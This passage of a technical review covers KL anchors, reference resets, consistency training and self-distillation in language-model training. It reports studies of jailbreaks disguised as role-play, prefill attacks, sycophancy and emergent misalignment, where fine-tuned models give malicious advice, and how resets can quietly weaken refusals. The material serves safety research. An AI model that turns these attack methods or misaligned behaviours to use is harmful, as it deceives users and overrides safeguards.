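A short test would therefore make the frozen and EMA anchors look much alike. The training log could be even more misleading. The EMA run settles 50 units ahead of its anchor and the frozen run 100 units ahead, so the EMA run's logged KL divergence is only a quarter as large. After 10,000 updates, however, the EMA run is 50 times as far from the starting model as the frozen run. A developer who uses a moving anchor can detect this drift by also logging the KL divergence from the original model, without penalising it.

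The calculation overstates how far a real model would move, because the reward gradient usually shrinks as the model gets better at its task. If the model stops moving, the EMA anchor catches up with it and the penalty disappears. A frozen anchor keeps pulling the model back, but more weakly in some directions than in others. Zhang and Ba define λ as an average over the training prompts, so if a direction barely affects the responses to those prompts, λ is close to zero and the resting distance g/(βλ) is very large.

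### When the anchor makes training oscillate

The factor η − αβλ determines what happens to a disturbance in the lead. The disturbance dies out if the factor lies between −1 and 1. Since η is below 1 and the other quantities are not negative, only the lower limit matters, which gives the stability condition of Zhang and Ba:

αβλ_max < 1 + η

Here λ_max is the largest λ in any direction. At η = 0.99, there are three cases:

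- Below 0.99, the lead settles smoothly.
- Between 0.99 and 1.99, the model overshoots and the disturbance changes sign at every update, but it still dies out. At 1.5, for example, the factor is −0.51, so the disturbance roughly halves each time.
- Above 1.99, the disturbance grows. At 2.5, the factor is −1.51.

The corresponding limit for a frozen anchor is 2, so a slow EMA hardly changes the range of safe settings. With Zhang and Ba's learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.001, λ_max would have to reach about two billion before plain gradient descent became unstable. But they used a version of Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, so this number does not apply directly to their runs.

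They also updated the anchor only once every 10 steps, as some deep Q-learning implementations do with their target networks. At η = 0.99, this makes the anchor trail the model by about 1,000 steps instead of 100. In the example with αβλ = 0.01, the model's speed would fall from 50% of the unpenalised speed to about 9%. So η is of little use for judging how strict an anchor is unless one also knows how often the anchor moves.

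### What repeated resets do to the optimum

The effect of a reset is easiest to calculate when training reaches the optimum each time. The first round multiplies the reference distribution by exp(R/β). After the reset, the second round multiplies the result by exp(R/β) again. After n rounds, the model is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(nR(y)/β) / Z

This is the optimum for a single run with the original reference and a penalty of β/n. Resetting the reference therefore weakens the penalty, even though β stays the same in the configuration file.

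In the earlier example of a faulty reward model, a frozen reference with β = 1 holds compliance with the harmful request at 2.7% however long training lasts. With resets, compliance rises to 6.9% in the second round, 17% in the third and 60% in the fifth, though each round looks like a modest change from the one before.

In principle, a reset is also a chance to test the model before making it the new reference. In NVIDIA's runs, resets usually followed a fall or plateau in validation scores. The validation set covered competition mathematics, programming, graduate-level science, instruction following and a graph-colouring puzzle. None of these tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If the model had become less likely to refuse them, a reset would have made the lower refusal rate the baseline.

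Sometimes a developer only needs to limit how quickly the model changes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to reason in fewer tokens by discounting the reward for long reasoning. If the model changes too quickly, it can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The method therefore penalises distance from a reference that it regularly replaces with the current model. This discourages sudden changes but still lets responses become much shorter eventually, which a frozen reference would hinder.

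### Gains from a moving anchor

Zhang and Ba tested an EMA anchor on two kinds of task. For the first, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems:

| Test | Before RL | GRPO, frozen anchor | EMA-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 44.6% | 50.8% | 53.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.6% | 40.0% | 44.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 27.7% | 29.8% |
| Average of six tests | 43.0% | 50.3% | 52.8% |

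The full method, EMA-PG, combines the EMA anchor with a more exact KL estimator. The paper attributes these results to the anchor alone in its discussion but to both changes in its abstract, so the anchor's share of the gain is unclear. But in the search experiment described earlier, the anchor alone added 3.6 points to GRPO's average, and the new estimator then added more. With the new estimator, η = 0.99 worked best and also beat a frozen anchor.

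The model also became more likely to solve a mathematics problem at least once in 16 attempts. RL often raises the average score while narrowing the range of solutions a model tries, so the improvement suggests the EMA anchor helped preserve variety.

The benefit of a moving anchor may come partly from a looser constraint. At the same β, a moving anchor restrains the model less than a frozen one, and Shah and colleagues found that lowering β raised scores even with a frozen reference. Comparing a moving anchor with frozen anchors at a range of β values would show whether moving the anchor has any advantage over lowering β.

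TR-DPO's results suggest that the exact lag is not critical, at least in preference training. In a test on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best EMA results with η between 0.4 and 0.5, which keeps the reference only about two updates behind. Copying the model every 512 updates also gave significant improvements on both of their datasets. Moving the reference might also help because DPO's gradient fades once the model prefers the better response by a wide enough margin relative to the reference. Copying the model into the reference resets that margin to zero, so the gradient recovers.

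### Training without a reference

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and academic partners, removed the KL penalty. It argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. This argument is weak on its own, since a penalty is most useful when a model would otherwise move far.

The reward used in *DAPO* gives a reason to drop the KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model. In RLHF, a reward model can become less reliable as responses grow less like those it was trained on, and the penalty limits that problem. *DAPO* instead gives a response 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and −1 if it doesn't. This check works equally well however unusual the reasoning is, but it ignores everything except the answer, so it doesn't preserve other behaviour that the penalty might have.

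*DAPO* trained a 32-billion-parameter model without a reference and raised its AIME 2024 score from near zero to 50%, compared with 30% for a basic version of GRPO. Large-scale RL can therefore succeed without a reference, but this result doesn't show that removing it helped, because the step-by-step breakdown attributes the 20-point gain over basic GRPO to other changes, such as filtering out prompts that are too easy or too hard. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in dropping the reference.

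Training without a reference model still limits each round of updates. GRPO and PPO clip the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model sampled it. *DAPO* sets the upper limit at 1.28. Once a rewarded token passes that limit, raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective until the next batch. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise to about 1.28% in one batch, but at that rate it passes 50% after 16 batches. In effect, clipping uses a reference that is at most one batch old. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* also notes that clipping changes the incentive without guaranteeing a bound.

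Whether to keep the penalty also depends on the starting model. *DAPO* started from a base model, trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant, so there was little trusted behaviour to lose. *Scaling Up RL* notes that arguments for removing the penalty often apply to such models, whereas NVIDIA started from a model that could already reason well.

### Evidence for keeping a penalty

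NVIDIA's main evidence concerns entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. With no penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training. A penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced the fall, but so did *DAPO*'s higher clipping limit and a bonus that switched on when entropy became too low. NVIDIA combined the penalty with the higher clipping limit. A reference model is therefore one way to preserve variety, but a developer who cares only about variety could use the clipping limit or the bonus, which take less compute.

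Zhang and Ba found that full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, collapsed unless they kept a small KL penalty. They used *DAPO*'s clipping limits, so the higher upper limit was not enough to prevent collapse in their runs. *DAPO* trained a much larger model without a penalty and reported steady improvement. The two projects differed in their models, tasks and starting points, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The results do suggest that a recipe that works without a penalty on one model may fail on another.

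The penalty matters more in asynchronous training, where outdated copies of the model generate the responses. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on school mathematics problems and gradually lowered β during the first half of the run. Lower final values tended to give better accuracy, until training became unstable at around 0.003. When the copies received new weights every four updates instead of every two, even 0.004 was too low, apparently because older data required a stronger penalty. Shah and colleagues also needed a penalty to keep their asynchronous runs stable. Citing Bartoldson and colleagues, they add that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

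Practice on keeping the reference penalty was still mixed in 2026. Zhang and Ba describe a KL term as common in large training runs, citing examples from 2025. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, from November 2026, keeps the reference penalty in its GRPO experiments but also presents a variant without one.

### Safety under a moving anchor

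Nearly all of these experiments measure how well a model solves problems, which is a poor test of whether it has kept its other behaviour. For example, a model could gain three points on OlympiadBench while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

Gorbatovski and colleagues gave models 150 provocative prompts and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 10 on qualities such as coherence, correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. They also measured each model's KL divergence from the original model, not from its moving reference. At the same KL divergence, models with moving references consistently scored higher than those with frozen ones. This comparison avoids the problem of unequal constraints and is good evidence that moving further from the starting model need not make responses worse.

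But the models in this test were trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless responses. This pushed them towards harmlessness, so letting the reference follow them would help consolidate that change. RL on mathematics or web search gives no reward for refusing a harmful request. If refusals weaken as a side effect, a frozen reference keeps pulling the model back towards its original behaviour on any training prompts where the change appears. An EMA anchor gradually shifts towards the weaker behaviour, and the penalty then discourages a return to the original.

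## Consistency training and self-distillation: the model's own output as a fixed target

In consistency training, an earlier version of a model answers a plain prompt, and the current model is trained to match that answer when given a more misleading version of the prompt. A KL penalty also compares the model with an earlier version, but does so to limit change. On-policy self-distillation similarly trains a model to match a copy of itself that has extra information. Consistency training and self-distillation both keep the target fixed on the assumption that it is better than the output being trained.

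### How BCT and ACT hold the clean answer

A sycophantic model agrees with a user's wrong answer. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, for example as role-play, so that a model will fulfil it. Models often respond well to a clean prompt, which leaves out the wrong answer or disguise, but badly to a wrapped prompt, which includes it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma and Gemini models to treat the two prompts alike.

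Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier method by Chua and colleagues, works on the model's output:

1. Before training, the initial model answers each clean prompt.
2. The developer pairs each answer with the wrapped version of its prompt.
3. The model trains for one pass through these pairs, making each stored answer more likely in response to the wrapped prompt.

This procedure needs no explicit stop-gradient because the target is stored text, which has no gradient and stays the same when the weights change. Averaged over many sampled answers, the loss equals a constant plus the forward KL from the initial model's distribution on the clean prompt to the trained model's distribution on the wrapped prompt.

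Activation consistency training (ACT) instead works on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and updates. Let h be these numbers at one layer and token. The loss is the average over layers and matching tokens of

‖h(wrapped; θ) − sg(h(clean; θ_init))‖²

where θ are the current weights and θ_init the initial ones. The stop-gradient in this formula is redundant, because the initial weights are already constants.

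Matching every token made training diverge, so Irpan and colleagues matched only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. They had first tested the idea without training, by copying activations from the clean prompt into a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's run on the wrapped prompt. This raised the model's rate of avoiding sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Training with ACT raised it only to 64%, less than half of the gain from copying.

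### What a symmetric loss would allow

If neither side were held fixed, training could move the clean answer towards the wrapped one. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time when the request is clean and 10% of the time when it is wrapped. The refusal logits are then 4.6 and −2.2. If each logit has its own weight, minimising the squared gap moves both to 1.2, a refusal rate of 77%. The rates now match, but the model complies with the clean request 23% of the time instead of 1%. If the clean logit is held fixed, training raises the refusal rate for the wrapped request to 99% as well.

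A symmetric loss would also allow the model to give one answer to every prompt, much like collapse in SimSiam. Targets from the initial model prevent this because they differ between prompts.

But prompts share weights in a real network, which can reverse the comparison. Suppose the logit for refusing is the sum of a general tendency, which affects every request, and the effect of the wrapper, which starts at −6.8. Suppose also that the model initially refuses a harmless request 1% of the time. Training with small steps then gives these refusal rates:

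| Training loss | Harmful, clean | Harmful, wrapped | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 99% | 10% | 1% |
| Neither side held | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| Current clean answer held by a stop-gradient | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Initial clean answer held | 99.97% | 99% | 23% |

If gradients flow through both sides, the model's general tendency to refuse cancels out of the gap between the clean and wrapped prompts, so training changes only the wrapper's effect. If gradients flow only through the wrapped side, training can also close the gap by making the model refuse more of everything. A target computed from the current weights rises with this general tendency, so the tendency rises twice as far as with a frozen target.

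A large network probably lies between these two examples. The frozen target protects against the first danger, a weaker clean refusal, but the clean behaviour can still change. Neither BCT nor ACT includes a penalty for refusing harmless requests more often.

### Sycophancy and jailbreak results

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues used questions from ARC, OpenBookQA and BigBench-Hard, and added a statement that the user preferred a wrong answer. They then tested the models on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong answer:

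| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | Trained on GPT-3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 81.4% |

BCT reduced general ability very little. Accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell only for Gemini, from 90.3% to 89.1%, and rose slightly for the other four models. ACT lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points for the smallest Gemma model and for Gemini.

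For jailbreaks, they disguised harmful requests from HarmBench in several ways, which gave between 830 and 1,330 training examples per model. ClearHarm and WildguardTest measured how often attacks succeeded, and XSTest and WildJailbreak measured how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

| Training | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
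|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. This is the kind of side effect we would expect from the shared-weights example. Irpan and colleagues chose the settings that best balanced safety and helpfulness on other tests, and some of their other BCT runs lost less helpfulness but also gained less safety. They expect adding harmless requests to the training data would help. The two tests of harmless requests contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so their results are less precise than the attack rates.

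ACT and BCT change a model in different ways. In a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, BCT made the answers more consistent but moved the activations on clean and wrapped prompts further apart, while ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. Using both on Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone, possibly because the BCT gradient was much larger.

### Fresh and stale targets

BCT resembles ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, except that the answers must come from the model being trained. Irpan and colleagues give two reasons for this rule. Stored answers can follow an outdated policy on what the model should refuse, and answers from a weaker model can make a stronger one worse.

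The first reason holds almost by construction, since the targets always reflect the model's current training. The evidence for the second is mixed. Training Gemini on GPT-3.5's answers to the sycophancy questions cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, a loss that BCT avoided. In the jailbreak tests, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more willing to help with harmless requests after training on Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers than after BCT, though it also resisted fewer attacks. Gemini 2.0 Flash is only one generation older, so its answers may not have been stale enough to do much harm. Even so, MMLU accuracy after jailbreak training was 0.5 to 1.6 points higher with fresh answers for all three models that Irpan and colleagues compared.

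Fresh targets don't guarantee good results either. DPO can use the same clean answers while also pushing the model away from its wrapped answers. With this method, Gemini avoided sycophancy less often, with the rate falling from 86% to 73%.

### Choosing what to match

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared BCT and ACT with two new methods. MLPCT matches activations inside the network's feed-forward blocks, and AttCT matches its attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. For the new methods, they trained only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) and switched it off when processing the clean prompt, so the original model produced the target without a second full copy in memory.

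The sycophancy and jailbreak results are averages over five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. On the main measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, AttCT scored 0.019 and MLPCT 0.19, both well ahead of BCT. ACT did best on MMLU questions with a suggested answer. AttCT also did best against jailbreaks, though its lead over ACT was within the margin of error. On Google's models, by contrast, BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT, so the best quantity to match evidently depends on the model and the training setup.

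BCT worked better against two other threats. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's response, such as an agreement to help. BCT eliminated the extra compliance these attacks caused, while the losses of the other three methods gave almost no useful training signal. Gautam and colleagues also tested a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that produces distressed-sounding text when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. BCT nearly eliminated this behaviour, but all three internal methods made it worse than before training. The researchers had edited the tone of the BCT targets in this test, so the targets were not purely the model's own output.

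### A better-informed copy as the teacher

BCT holds the answer to a prompt that leaves something out. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) holds the predictions from a prompt that adds something. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, use one language model in two roles:

1. The student receives a mathematics problem and writes a response.
2. The teacher, which is the same model with a reference solution added to its prompt, processes that response and gives its own probabilities for each next token. It writes nothing itself.
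3. The loss measures the divergence between the two sets of probabilities at each token.
4. The gradient flows only through the student.

With forward KL, the gradient for each token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, whereas GRPO gives one reward for a whole response. Zhao and colleagues matched GRPO's accuracy with responses of at most 1,024 tokens, compared with 16,000 for GRPO. The reduction in compute is smaller, because the teacher must also process each response. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of the field, cites timings of 20.6 seconds for an OPSD update and 11.2 seconds for a GRPO update.

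Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, replace the reference solution with feedback, such as an error message or one of the model's own successful responses to the same problem. Their method, SDPO, scored 48.8% on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. They explain that the stop-gradient prevents the teacher from moving towards the student and ignoring the feedback. In BCT, the corresponding danger is that the clean answer moves towards the wrapped one.

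Training can also improve both the teacher and the student, as in *π*-Distill, from *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), where the two share weights. But the training text comes from the teacher's responses, so the student gets less training on the mistakes it makes in its own responses.

### How fast the teacher should move

Zhao and colleagues use the frozen initial model as the teacher. The teacher could instead be the current student behind a stop-gradient, an exponential moving average of the student, a copy of the student that is updated occasionally, or a trust-region teacher, which combines the predictions of the initial and current models.

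*Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the formula for the trust-region teacher. For a weight w between 0 and 1, it is

q ∝ (initial teacher)^(1−w) × (current teacher)^w

Setting w to 0 gives the frozen teacher, and 1 gives the current one. At w = 0.01, if the current teacher's log-odds for one token over another shift by 5 nats, the combined teacher's log-odds shift by only 0.05 nats. An EMA teacher's log-odds would eventually shift by the full 5 nats, but the combined teacher keeps 99% of its weight on the initial model however long training lasts.

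Three groups compared these teachers on Qwen3-8B, with very different results. The first column gives the best programming score up to step 90, the middle two give final accuracy on chemistry questions, and the last gives accuracy on competition mathematics:

| Teacher | Programming, 90 steps | Chemistry, 100 steps | Chemistry, 300 steps | Mathematics, up to 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current student | 36.1% | stopped early | not tested | 65.8% |
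| Frozen | 48.8% | 69.7% | 72.5% | 48.0% |
| EMA | 49.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% | below 65.8% |
| Copy every 50 steps | not tested | 75.5% | 0% | not reported |
| Trust region | 50.6% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Copy only after progress | not tested | not tested | 80.6% | not tested |

In Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiments, training with the current student as teacher eventually diverged. The other three teachers are hard to rank by their best scores, which have standard errors of up to 0.9 points, but the EMA and trust-region teachers also led the frozen one by about a point on average accuracy during training. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that the teacher improves by sharing the student's progress, but that progress had little time to reach the teacher. With η = 0.99, about 40% of the EMA teacher's weight still came from the initial model after 90 steps. The trust-region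 teacher gave the current model a weight of only about 1%.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports the same ordering in another setting. A frozen teacher was stable but did worse, using the current student as the teacher made training diverge, and an EMA teacher was stable and did best. The paper attributes the divergence to small random changes in token probabilities, which the loop between student and teacher amplifies.

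*When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares how often to copy the student into the teacher when training on chemistry. With a copy at every step, responses grew longer until training had to stop. With a copy every two steps, training collapsed at step 87. Copying every 50 steps gave the best score after 100 steps, but in a longer run accuracy fell from 74% to zero within two steps, at step 189, and never recovered. Training also collapsed in all six repeats of the 50-step schedule, three random seeds on chemistry and three on biology, but it did not collapse on physics or tool use.

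They attribute the collapse to the teacher copy made at step 150, when the student's outputs had temporarily become unusually random. Training against that teacher reinforced the unstable state, and later copies left no good version to return to. A control run supports this explanation: with the teacher frozen from step 100 onward, training did not collapse and ended at 76.5%.

Guo and colleagues argue more broadly that a teacher needs periods in which it doesn't change at all. Their results with shorter copying intervals support this less well. Copying every 10 or 20 steps gave lower scores than both the frozen and EMA teachers, even though the teacher stayed fixed between copies. Their evidence comes mainly from the 50-step schedule, in which only one copy happened early enough to affect the test at step 100.

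The EMA teacher never collapsed, but it drifted. Its η was 0.96, so after 100 steps less than 2% of its weight came from the initial model. The randomness of the student's outputs rose steadily through the 300-step run, and accuracy peaked at 79.8% before falling to 71.3% by the end. The simple frozen teacher finished slightly higher, at 72.5%.

Their own method copies the student into the teacher only if enough steps have passed, the reward has risen since the last copy, and the longest responses are not too long relative to the average. It made three copies, the last at step 130, and accuracy kept improving after that while the teacher stayed frozen. Without the reward condition, it made six copies and collapsed at step 218.

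According to the paper's appendix, the teacher in this comparison receives a successful response from the same group, or other feedback if there is none. This contradicts Robert and Qader, who say the teacher gets no extra information, and makes the comparison more relevant to self-distillation than the review suggests.

### Why one current teacher succeeded

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, found the opposite in the mathematics tests. Refreshing the teacher after every update beat freezing it by about 18 points on Qwen3-8B and 35 points on Qwen3-4B. It also beat EMA updates and periodic copying.

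They traced the frozen teacher's weakness to how it handled wrong answers. Even with the correct solution in its prompt, it assigned an average probability of 94.5% to ending the response after a wrong answer. Where a response did reconsider, it assigned only 22% to the word that began this, such as "Wait". When the teacher was updated along with the student, both became much less likely to stop after a mistake and more likely to reconsider.

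The type of divergence may explain part of the disagreement. Yin and colleagues used forward KL, while Guo and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with a mixture of the two. When Yin and colleagues tried Jensen–Shannon, accuracy was 18.0%, slightly below the untrained model's 19.5%. They also placed the solution in the model's own turn instead of the user's, which raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on the 8B model.

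The meaning of "drift" also differed. With the current teacher, the average response length in the mathematics tests grew from about 3,900 to 19,000 tokens, and the tests allowed 32,000. Guo and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens and treated runaway length as a sign of collapse. Longer reasoning can help on competition mathematics, but it can hurt if the limit cuts off the response before the answer.

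Qwen3-8B could already reason at length. Yin and colleagues trained it with its built-in thinking mode switched off. With that mode on, the original model scored 62.1%, close to the 65.8% it scored after training. The moving teacher may have worked partly because the loop amplified a useful behaviour the model already had. The reported runs also lasted at most 200 steps, about when the 50-step schedule collapsed on chemistry.

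Copying the student into the teacher can also change how the teacher uses the solution, because the two roles share weights and the student is trained to answer without it. *ReSAIL* (2026) adds a second loss that keeps the model's predictions with the extra information close to those of the current frozen teacher. Training can then change the student role while preserving the teacher role for the next round.

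None of these comparisons measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Hübotter and colleagues did test whether training on programming made the model worse at instruction following, writing and general knowledge. The average score fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO. This is mildly encouraging, but Robert and Qader cite another study in which dense self-distillation caused more forgetting than GRPO when a model learned several tasks in sequence.

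### When the held side is wrong

In the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when clean but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. This filter ensures that the answer held fixed as the target is the better one. Without it, a model that already answered some harmful requests would learn to answer every wrapped version of them too, and Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe. Gautam and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani (2026) showing that consistency training can reinforce a model's existing misalignment.

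The sycophancy training had a weaker safeguard, because it included questions that the model answered wrongly on the clean prompt. For those questions, BCT replaces one wrong answer with another or leaves the same one in place. The test used only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored every suggestion would do well, even if it also ignored users who correctly pointed out a mistake. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much.

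In self-distillation, the teacher usually does have better information, but this doesn't make it a better teacher. Hübotter and colleagues gave the teacher different kinds of feedback and measured both its own accuracy and that of the student it trained:

| Feedback given to the teacher | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Program output, such as errors | 32.5% | 39.9% |
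| A successful solution | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Adding the program output to a successful solution barely changed the teacher's accuracy but improved the student by nearly six points.

*PAST* (2026) proves that a student can learn nothing from a perfect teacher. In one example, the task is to write ten identical binary digits, and the student chooses each digit at random, so it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher receives the last digit of the student's finished response and predicts that digit at every position, so it would always succeed if it wrote the answer itself. The student doesn't have access to that digit while writing, so it can only learn the teacher's prediction averaged over both possible last digits. That average gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every position, as the student already does. Training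 therefore changes nothing, although the student could have solved the task by repeating its first digit.

Sometimes the student learns to act as though it had the missing information. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), a model solved mathematics problems better when it was given any of three kinds of extra information. After distillation, students that received only the question sometimes referred to "the given solution", which did not exist. More than half of the total difference between teacher and student came from 3% of tokens, so a few such phrases could make up much of the training signal. Zhao and colleagues had a related problem with stylistic words, so they limited how much any one word could contribute to the loss.

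A teacher that has the answer is also less likely to express uncertainty. Robert and Qader cite experiments by Kaur and colleagues in which self-distillation reduced accuracy by up to a relative 17% in models trained to reason at length. The teacher discouraged words such as "wait" and "maybe", which a student without the answer needs when it explores alternatives. They also cite a test by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which average accuracy rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%, a loss of variety that average accuracy alone would not show.

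Misleading information is more dangerous because the loss does not test whether the teacher is correct. Suppose a student takes the right step 60% of the time, and a faulty reference solution leads the teacher to take it only 10% of the time. Training pushes the student down to 10%, where the loss is zero. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of extra information and found that choosing among them by reverse KL can favour misleading ones. A large gap between student and teacher can come from an error by either one. Choosing information by how much of the gap falls on the student's errors worked better than choosing at random, but a developer must first know where those errors are.

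A reward that checks the final answer supplies some of this missing evidence. The same paper found that strong extra information could improve on GRPO and speed up early learning when the two were combined. But fixed information could become redundant as the student improved, and it could encourage overfitting on small datasets.

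## Emergent misalignment: does a KL penalty protect safe behaviour in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers can make it behave badly on subjects the training data never mention, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave stereotypically malicious responses to unrelated prompts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

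*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the better-known problem of fine-tuning that weakens refusals. A model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, while an emergently misaligned model may suggest self-harm to someone who asked an everyday lifestyle question.

The original model almost never gives such answers, so a KL penalty towards it is a natural defence.

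### A penalty computed on the harmful data

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The four training datasets contained subtly harmful answers: bad legal, medical and security advice, and code with hidden vulnerabilities. Each run used 5,400 examples. The training was supervised fine-tuning, in which the data supply the answers and there is no reward.

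The loss was the usual one for predicting the training answers, plus λ times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. Both terms used the same harmful text. At each token, the first term pulls the model towards the harmful answer and the second towards what the original model would have predicted. Neither term involves any other kind of question, so the penalty can protect general behaviour only indirectly, through the weights that all questions share.

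They then asked each model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also tested the models on held-out questions from the training domain. The 7B results with λ = 0.1 were:

| Harmful data | General misalignment, no penalty | With KL penalty | In-domain misalignment, no penalty | With KL penalty |
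|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the general misalignment on every dataset, but misalignment stayed above the original model's 0.08%. The share of incoherent answers to general questions also fell, from 11–23% to 0.5–2.3%, so the penalty didn't lower the misalignment score by producing more incoherent answers, which don't count as misaligned.

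Each figure comes from a single run, and the paper also gives 3.0% for the legal dataset at the same λ, so differences of a point or less between methods mean little. Kaczér and colleagues chose λ after comparing five values on these same datasets, which may make the results look slightly better than they are. But a fall from 25% to 2% is far too large for either problem to explain. General misalignment also fell in the 32B model, from 40.8% to 5.8% on the legal data and from 35.4% to 2.5% on the medical data.

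The absolute percentages are less reliable than the comparisons between methods. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that scores for identical answers change substantially with the judge and the threshold. Kaczér and colleagues had GPT-4o rescore a subset of the answers and found that the absolute scores could shift but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

### What the penalty stops a model from learning

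The penalty also reduced misalignment within the training domain. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback, although it seems beneficial when the training data is bad medical advice, because they have in mind a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. The company wants to stop bad behaviour from spreading without blocking the unusual behaviour a customer is trying to teach.

How much the two effects can be separated depends on the dataset, as the results for different values of λ show:

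| λ | Legal, general | Legal, in-domain | Code, general | Code, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 22.7% | 4.0% | 51.6% |
| 0.01 | 23.5% | 22.1% | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.03 | 18.4% | 19.6% | 0.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 9.2% | 0.4% | 25.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 7.5% |

When the model was fine-tuned on code, a KL penalty with weight λ = 0.03 removed most of the general misalignment and left the narrow behaviour almost intact. On legal advice, the same λ removed only about a quarter of the general misalignment, and stronger penalties suppressed the narrow behaviour as well. A company that did not know what its customers would upload could not choose one λ that suited both datasets.

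The KL penalty's drawback was clearer on a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems that gave the operators new meanings, such as swapping + and × so that 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the three versions with redefined operators. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0–1%, the same as before training. On problems with the normal operators, the KL run had the highest accuracy, at 48%, compared with 37% for ordinary fine-tuning.

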